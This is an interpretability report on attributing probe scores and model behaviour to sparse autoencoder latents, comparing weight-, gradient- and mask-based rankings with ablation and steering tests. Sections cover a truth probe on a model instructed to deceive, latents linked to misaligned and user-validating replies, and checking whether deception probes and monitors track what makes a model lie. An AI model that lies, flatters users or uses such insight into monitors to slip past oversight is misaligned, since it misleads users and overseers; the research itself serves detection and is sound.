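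Retraining is useful when the aim is a better classifier, as it was for Marks and colleagues. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for the same task from passing the edited latents to the original classifier and to a newly trained one. Reporting both also makes sense for attribution. If the original probe fails but the retrained one doesn't, the original relied on these latents even though other parts of the activation carry the same information.

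### Controls that remove something

Ablating a random set of latents of equal size is a weak control because most latents are inactive on any given input. If 1% of latents are active on an input, a random set of 16 contains 0.16 active ones on average. The control therefore subtracts nothing on most inputs, and almost any set of active latents would have a larger effect.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses a stricter control set, adding latents in random order until the vector they remove is about as long as the one the tested set removes. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) instead compares each latent with five random latents of similar activation at the same positions. In Gemma-2-2B, removing latents tied to a single token damaged the model's logits more than removing these controls. This held even for the quarter of latents with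 the weakest activations, so strong activation alone can't explain the result.

An ablation with a good control can show that the removed vectors matter to the model, but it doesn't show that a label such as "insults" describes them correctly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) freezes parts of an SAE at random values and finds that the resulting SAE does nearly as well as a fully trained one at some kinds of editing.

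### A truth probe under instructions to deceive

In an experiment with Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, Tiwari and colleagues measured both the probe and the model. The model answered True or False to each factual statement, with instructions to answer incorrectly. The statements covered cities, Spanish translations, inventors, animal classes, chemical symbols and general facts, in plain and negated forms.

The task comes from *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), where probes on this model were only 48 to 53% accurate in the first ten layers and most accurate around layer 21. Tiwari and colleagues used layer 20, the nearest layer with a suitable SAE, which had 16,384 latents. They read the activation at the last token of the prompt. Their truth direction separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98, even though the model had been instructed to deceive.

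The ablation experiment compared five sets of 16 latents. An answer counted as changed if the model's preference between True and False switched. The probe's shift is the relative change in w·h, so a shift of 0.399 is a change of about 40%. The figures are averages over five runs of 600 statements each.

| Set | How they chose the 16 latents | Answers changed | Probe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-aware mask | Largest trained multipliers for reproducing the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
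| Shared | High in both the weight-only and gradient-only rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Weight-only | Largest absolute value of w·d_i | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Gradient-only | Largest average sensitivity of the model's True-or-False preference to the latent | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | Drawn at random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Only 12 latents are in the top 100 of both rankings, so the shared set includes lower-ranked latents than the other sets do.

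Every output was still True or False after the ablations. That is a lenient check, since a badly damaged model could pass it by always answering False. A better sign is that the probabilities for the next token changed only modestly. The divergence between the distributions before and after ablation averaged 0.11 nats for the shared set and 0.05 for the weight-only set. (It is zero when the distributions are identical.)

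Tiwari and colleagues also removed the probe's whole direction from the activation, which sets w·h to zero. This changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect the model's output. Masking the 16 latents changed about as many, 17.6%.

### Weights alone against weights and activations

The mask multiplies each latent's weight by its activation and approximates the probe's score as

Σ a_i (w·d_i) z_i

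where a_i is latent i's multiplier, between 0 and 1. Every multiplier starts at 0.5. Training adjusts them to reduce the squared difference from the real score, plus a penalty of 0.01 times their sum. (Both scores are first divided by the real score's standard deviation.) Thirty latents ended up with a multiplier above 0.5, and Tiwari and colleagues removed the top 16.

The mask changed nearly three times as many answers as the weight-only set, which is decent evidence against ranking latents by weight alone. Some latents with large weights are inactive on most texts, like the one for the rare slur in the toxicity example, but the weight-only latents in this experiment weren't all inactive. Removing them took away 13.9% of the activation's length. Removing the shared set took away 5.7% but changed twice as many answers, so the amount removed can't explain why the shared set did better. Tiwari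 and colleagues don't report this percentage for the mask, which may have removed more than either set.

The gradient-only ranking has a similar flaw. It measures how strongly the model would respond to a change in a latent but ignores whether the latent is active, and ablating an inactive latent subtracts nothing.

The mask is close to a ranking by contribution, but its terms (w·d_i) z_i measure contributions against zero. Explaining why true statements score higher than false ones requires the change in activation between them, Δz_i. A latent with the same high activation on every statement contributes nothing to that gap, but the mask may include it because it helps match the overall level of the score. This could plausibly happen here because the real score also includes the constant w·b_dec and the error, which the mask can approximate only with latents.

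The other difference is that training determines which latents to keep. A latent's contribution depends only on its own weight and change in activation, but its multiplier depends on which other latents are available. If two latents supply the same signal, the penalty can cause the mask to drop one even though both contribute.

The mask's success therefore supports multiplying weights by activations, but it doesn't directly test v_i Δz_i. A direct test would be to remove the 16 latents that contribute most to the gap between true and false statements and count the changed answers. Tiwari and colleagues didn't include a set chosen this way. Karvonen and colleagues ranked latents by contribution, but they measured only the probe.

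### Do the probe and the model really diverge?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the latents most aligned with the probe mainly affect the probe and have weak effects on behaviour. They add that the probe shifts in the opposite direction to behaviour. The comparison between the weight-only and shared sets fits this description, as does a further set of latents that rank high for the probe but not for the model. Ablating this further set changed about 6% of answers.

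The mask had the largest effect on both the probe and the model, and the random set had the smallest. If the shared set is left out, the other four rank in the same order on both measures. The results show that the effects on the probe and the model can diverge, but not that they usually do.

The shared set is still interesting. It changed two-thirds as many answers as removing the whole probe direction, and Tiwari and colleagues take this to mean that it localises the direction's effect. But it changed w·h by only about 5%, while removing the direction changed it by 100%. Most of the shared set's effect on the answers probably came from parts of the decoder directions that the probe doesn't read. (If the set raised the score on some statements and lowered it on others, an average could hide larger shifts along the probe's direction.)

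The changes were also mostly in one direction. In a test of the shared set on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from True to False and only 4 from False to True. This is partly because the model had originally answered True 710 times, so few answers could change from False to True. But True answers were also more likely to change (12% did, compared with 4% of False answers).

Removing the latents did not make the model more honest. The share of factually correct answers fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, a net loss of 58 correct answers. Since 90 answers changed, 74 must have gone from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right. Tiwari and colleagues describe the effect as a fixed bias towards False, unrelated to factual correctness.

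Their counts suggest a more specific effect. At least 70 of the 86 changes from True to False were on true statements, although more than half of the model's True answers had been on false ones. A uniform push towards False would explain this only if the model had been less sure of its answers to true statements. That is possible, because the instruction to answer incorrectly favoured False on those statements. Otherwise, the latents carry some information about whether a statement is true, and the model more often followed the instruction to deceive when it lacked that information.

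As they removed more of the shared latents, working down the ranking, the fraction of answers that changed rose to 31% at 96 latents, then fell to 10% at 126. They attribute the fall to lower-ranked latents that push the answer the other way. Both rankings use absolute values, so latents with opposite effects can end up in the same set and cancel out. A large set with no effect may still contain latents that matter, so anyone running this test should plot the effect against the number of latents removed, and remove latents with positive and negative contributions separately.

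On new statements, removing the shared latents still changed more answers than removing the probe's other top latents, but the difference was smaller. Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents on one half of the data and removed them on the other. Removing 28 shared latents changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for an equal number of latents that ranked high only for the probe and 1.0% for random ones. The team trained the mask on all the statements, so its 17.6% was not measured on new ones.

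The effect also varied by subject. Tiwari and colleagues tested 70 statements in each of 12 categories, counting plain and negated forms separately. Among plain statements, removing the 16 shared latents changed 24% of answers about Spanish translations and 19% about inventors, but none about animal classes. Among negated statements, it changed 14% of answers about animal classes and none about inventors. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the model was too confident in some categories for a small ablation to change its answer. In their preprint, they tested behaviour in only one model, with one SAE at one layer, on a task with two possible answers.

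## Why a latent that moves the probe may not move the model

A latent's contribution to a probe's score depends on the probe's weights w, which the model doesn't use when it writes an answer. To estimate the latent's effect on the answer, one can use the same formula but replace w with a vector that describes how the model's output responds to changes in the activation.

### Replacing the weight with a gradient

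Let M be a number computed from the model's output, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. The gradient of M, written g, lists how fast M rises as each coordinate of h increases. A backward pass, the same calculation that computes weight updates during training, gives g for every token at once. The two formulas are then

change in the probe's score = (w·d_i) Δz_i

change in the model's output ≈ (g·d_i) Δz_i

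The estimated effect of ablating latent i uses Δz_i = r_i − z_i, where the reference r_i is zero or the latent's average activation. If the ablation covers several tokens, the estimate is the sum of the products over those tokens.

The formula for the model, unlike the one for the probe, is only a first-order approximation, because the layers between h and the output are nonlinear. This nonlinearity also makes g vary from text to text, while w is fixed.

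Suppose a chatbot receives the new comment from the toxicity example. The insult latent, which dominates the probe's score, is 0.9 higher than on harmless comments, so it contributes 2.0 × 0.9 = 1.80 to the score. If g·d_i for the log-probability of a refusal is only 0.05, the latent's estimated effect on that log-probability is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. This makes a refusal about 5% more likely, so the latent would barely affect the reply.

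Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced this approximation as a fast substitute for activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another text and reruns the model. Direct tests need a separate run for each latent, whereas one backward pass gives estimates for all of them. The saving matters for Dupre la Tour and Mossing, who typically use an SAE with 2 million latents. For token t, they compute

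δ_i,t = −(g_t·d_i) ((h_t − h̄)·d_i)

where h̄ is the average activation over many prompts and g_t is the gradient of the loss on a reply. The loss falls as the reply becomes more likely, so a positive δ means that the latent's direction made the reply more likely than it would have been at the average.

For simplicity, they use the dot product h·d_i in this version instead of z_i. The two can differ because decoder directions overlap. In the earlier example with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (1, 0) has a dot product of 0.6 with the second direction even if the second latent is inactive. Their formula can therefore attribute part of the score to an inactive latent, which the version with z_i avoids.

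Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using the gradient alone to find latents for steering, and the gradient times the activation to find latents that contributed to a particular reply. The weak result for Tiwari and colleagues' gradient-only set fits this distinction.

### Where the approximation fails

The first-order estimate assumes that the slope at the current activation stays the same up to the reference. Suppose the output is σ(x), x is 10, and one latent supplies all of the 10. Removing the latent lowers the output from almost 1 to 0.5. But the curve is nearly flat at 10, so the estimated drop is only 0.0005, which makes the latent look irrelevant.

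Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two kinds of failure that produce false negatives, where a component matters but appears not to. They proposed using the estimates to choose which components to test with real patching.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a second-order correction:

change in M ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the activation and H contains the second derivatives of M. The correction needs one more backward pass. Dividing the size of the correction by the size of the first-order estimate gives a reliability score, and a value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

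In the sigmoid example the score is 5, a clear warning. The corrected estimate is still a drop of only 0.003, because the curvature at 10 gives little information about the curve near 0. Dividing the removal into five equal steps and correcting each one gives a drop of 0.45, much closer to the true 0.50.

Zhang and Wang tested the method on attention heads and neurons in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They measured the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. First-order estimates had errors of 7 to 69%, depending on the model and task. With five corrected steps, the errors were 3 to 23% for completing sentences with the right name and for comparing numbers, but still 32 to 64% for recalling facts. On one task with Pythia-410M, a single correction raised the error from 22% to 47%.

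Most of the error in the estimates came from the layers after the patched component, and the component's own nonlinearity predicted it poorly. A latent with a simple activation function can therefore still have an unreliable estimate. In Pythia-410M, a reliability score above 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. The score is good enough for choosing which components to ablate, but not for discarding estimates without a test.

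### A regression on the model's own answers

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen) compares these gradient estimates with predictions from the one-latent regression described earlier. That regression uses the last token's dot product with the latent's decoder direction to predict the log-probability the model gives to the right answer, so it is not a concept probe.

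They fit the regression within groups of prompts that share a task, an answer and a length. Without this restriction, most of a typical coefficient would reflect differences between groups, such as some answers being easier than others.

The sizes of these mismatches can't be applied to a concept probe, because a toxicity score and a log-probability have no common unit. A weight of 2.0 in a toxicity probe doesn't predict how much the model's answer will change. But the reasons for the mismatches also apply to concept probes, since researchers fit those to activations from unedited texts too. If anything, a regression trained on the model's own output should have a better chance of predicting effects on that output than a probe trained on human labels.

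### Why observed activations don't determine the effect

Ordinary texts show how the output varies among the activations they produce, but an ablation or a steering vector can create an activation outside that set.

Suppose two texts have activations (0, 0) and (1, 0) and outputs 0 and 1. The output could be the first coordinate, or the first coordinate plus five times the second. Both rules fit the two texts exactly, but adding one unit to the second coordinate changes the output by 0 under the first rule and by 5 under the second. All correlations, rank tests and probe weights computed from these texts are the same under both rules, so we can't use them to tell which rule is true.

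Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the average edit points partly outside the directions in which the observed activations vary, the observations are compatible with any first-order effect at all, positive or negative. (The proof assumes that the output could be any function in a broad class.)

Their own data easily meet this condition. Each group had at most 11 prompts, so its activations could vary in at most 10 independent directions. Over 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions. This is almost inevitable with so few prompts, and larger samples would cover more directions. A gradient doesn't depend on which directions the prompts cover, because it comes from differentiating the model's computation.

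### Three sources of the gap

Guo and colleagues show that the gap between the regression's prediction and the first-order effect splits exactly into three terms:

prediction − first-order effect = curvature term + omitted-variable term − covariance term

For each term, they give a small example in which the other two terms are zero. The regression uses the activation x, or its first coordinate when x has two.

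| Source of the gap | Activations | Output | Edit | Regression's prediction | First-order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted variable | (X, X) | Second coordinate | Add 1 to the first coordinate | 1 | 0 |
| Edit varies with sensitivity | 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

In the curvature example, the line through the two observed points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at each point. The regression compares one text with another, while the gradient describes a small change to a single text's activation. If the relationship were a straight line, the regression and the gradient would give the same slope.

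The omitted-variable example has two coordinates that are always equal. The output depends only on the second, but a regression on the first alone gives it a slope of 1 because it rises and falls with the output. Editing only the first coordinate has no effect on the output. Latents that are active together cause the same problem, except that here the omitted variable can also be the same latent at another token.

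In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models that Guo and colleagues tested, 29 to 37% of latent-task pairs had a predicted ablation effect near zero but a noticeable first-order effect. In 212 of these 216 cases, the latent never fired at the last token, so the regression couldn't detect it.

Averaging each latent over all prompt tokens reduced the share of combinations for which the regression missed the edit from between 9 and 53%, depending on the model, to at most 2%. But the averaged regressions still overstated the typical effect by a factor of 3 or more, and their predictions had the opposite sign to the first-order effect in 16 to 54% of cases, so reading more tokens doesn't make a probe reliable for predicting the effects of interventions.

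The third example uses ablation, which changes each text's activation in proportion to how active the latent was. On one text, the latent and the slope are both 0, so ablation has no effect. On the other, the latent is at 2 and the slope is 1, so the first-order effect is −2. The average effect over both texts is −1. Multiplying the average edit, −1, by the average slope, 0.5, gives only −0.5, because the text with the larger edit is also the one on which the output is more sensitive.

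Rare latents are especially prone to this problem, because ablating them changes only a few texts and the model's sensitivity on the other texts is irrelevant. This covariance was larger than the product of the averages for 17 to 52% of latent-task pairs, depending on the model. It was still a small part of the gap between the regression and the gradient. Curvature and omitted variables made up 89 to 98% of the combined size of the terms in that gap.

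The third example also shows that a gradient estimate can be wrong. Setting the activation to 0 leaves the output unchanged on one text and lowers it by 1 on the other, an average change of −0.5. The regression happens to give this value, but the first-order effect is twice as large.

### How well the predictions matched real interventions

The experiments used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE each. The tasks included naming capitals, completing sentences with the right name and adding numbers. For the results in the table, Guo and colleagues first selected latents with a statistical test of how much each helped predict the answer's log-probability.

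| Model | Combinations of latent and task | First-order effect as a share of the regression coefficient, median | Correct sign for ablations, gradient | Correct sign for ablations, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The regression coefficients were typically 20 to 35 times as large as the first-order effects. Noise could cause part of this, because it makes small coefficients look larger. But in 20,000 simulations where the coefficient and the effect differed only by noise, the median share was never as low as the observed one in any of the four models. The Llama result is the least certain because it rests on only 23 combinations from seven tasks.

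For the last two columns, Guo and colleagues ablated one latent at a time and compared the actual change in the answer's log-probability with each prediction. The gradient's 91 to 97% is strong evidence that it predicts the direction of such changes. The regression's 17 to 35% is below 50% largely because they counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and the regression predicts zero whenever the latent is inactive at the last token. Its low score therefore doesn't mean that it usually predicts the opposite of what happens.

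Guo and colleagues give the example of the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent ranked first by the statistical test raised this only to 0.353, while ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The first ablation changed the activation four times as much as the second, so a large change to the activation was not enough to produce a large effect on the output. The gradient closely predicted the effect of each ablation. They chose this example after seeing the overall results and present it only as an illustration.

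They also steered the models by adding a multiple of a latent's decoder direction at the last token. With very small steps, which typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, the measured effect matched the gradient almost perfectly. This test was bound to succeed if the code was correct, since a gradient by definition describes the effect of small steps.

Larger steps are a more useful test. When the step equalled the latent's maximum observed activation, the gradient still had the right sign for 95 to 98% of the selected combinations. Its size was off by more than half in 4 to 24% of them, depending on the model. At five times the maximum activation, it was off by more than half in 65 to 74%.

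The ranking of latents also got worse as the steering steps grew. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether the latent with the largest gradient estimate also had the largest measured effect per unit of steering. It did in all 28 cases with steps of one standard deviation, in 16 with steps of one maximum activation, and in 5 with steps of five times the maximum. Choosing at random would be right in about 3 cases. Choosing by regression coefficient was right in only 1 to 3 cases at each step size.

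### Choosing latents from pairs of replies

Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied gradient attribution to the 35 matched pairs of misaligned and acceptable replies described earlier, and to 148 pairs from a second model, which sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. In both studies they ranked latents by the difference in attribution between the two replies in each pair.

As described, the method takes activations and gradients from the prompt tokens, which both replies share. A language model's activation at a token doesn't depend on later text, so the activations at these tokens are the same for both replies and only the gradients differ. The difference in attribution estimates how much each latent favoured one reply over the other. A linear probe on the same tokens would give both replies the same score, because neither its weights nor the activations change.

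Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the top 100 latents by steering with each one separately. They either suppressed the latent in the misaligned model or added it to a separate model without the behaviour, and GPT-5 graded the replies. In both studies, these latents did better than the top 100 by difference in activation, and they also changed behaviour more on average.

The same latent ranked first by attribution in both studies. It activated most strongly on emotionally charged political arguments, and steering with it produced provocative and aggressive text. Adding it increased misaligned replies by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent on either list. Ranking by attribution can therefore find latents with large effects, although the ranking in the misalignment study used only a few dozen pairs.

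The second study's activation ranking also compared two models instead of paired replies, so the benefit of gradients remains uncertain. A better control would have ranked latents by their activation difference on the tokens of the paired replies.

Steering is also an imperfect test of what caused the original replies. Adding a latent to a well-behaved model can produce the behaviour even if that latent was inactive when the misaligned model wrote its reply. Suppressing the latent in the misaligned model is a better test. A direct test of the attribution formula would be to set the latent to its average on the original prompts and measure the change in the replies' probabilities.

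### When the probe's contributions are enough

Someone auditing a monitor may want to know why it flagged a comment, or whether it gives political comments higher scores. Both questions are about the probe, so v_i Δz_i is the right calculation, together with the error term for a probe on activations. A latent for violent words may cause most of a monitor's false alarms without affecting the model's reply, and ranking latents by the gradient of the model's output would miss it.

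Explaining why the model gave an answer, or choosing latents to ablate or steer, requires evidence about the model. A reasonable procedure is to compute the gradient estimates at every token the intervention will change and shortlist the latents with the largest estimates. The shortlist also includes latents with poor reliability scores, because a latent can have a large effect even when its gradient is small. The next step is to ablate or steer with each shortlisted latent at the size that will be used in practice. Effects don't always add up, so latents that will be removed together also need testing together.

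Some claims need both calculations, such as the claim that a deception probe detects the latent that makes a model lie. If this is true, the latent should contribute to the difference in the probe's score between lies and honest answers, and ablating it should make the model lie less often. If only the first holds, the latent helps explain the probe's score but not the lying. If only the second holds, the probe detects something other than this latent.
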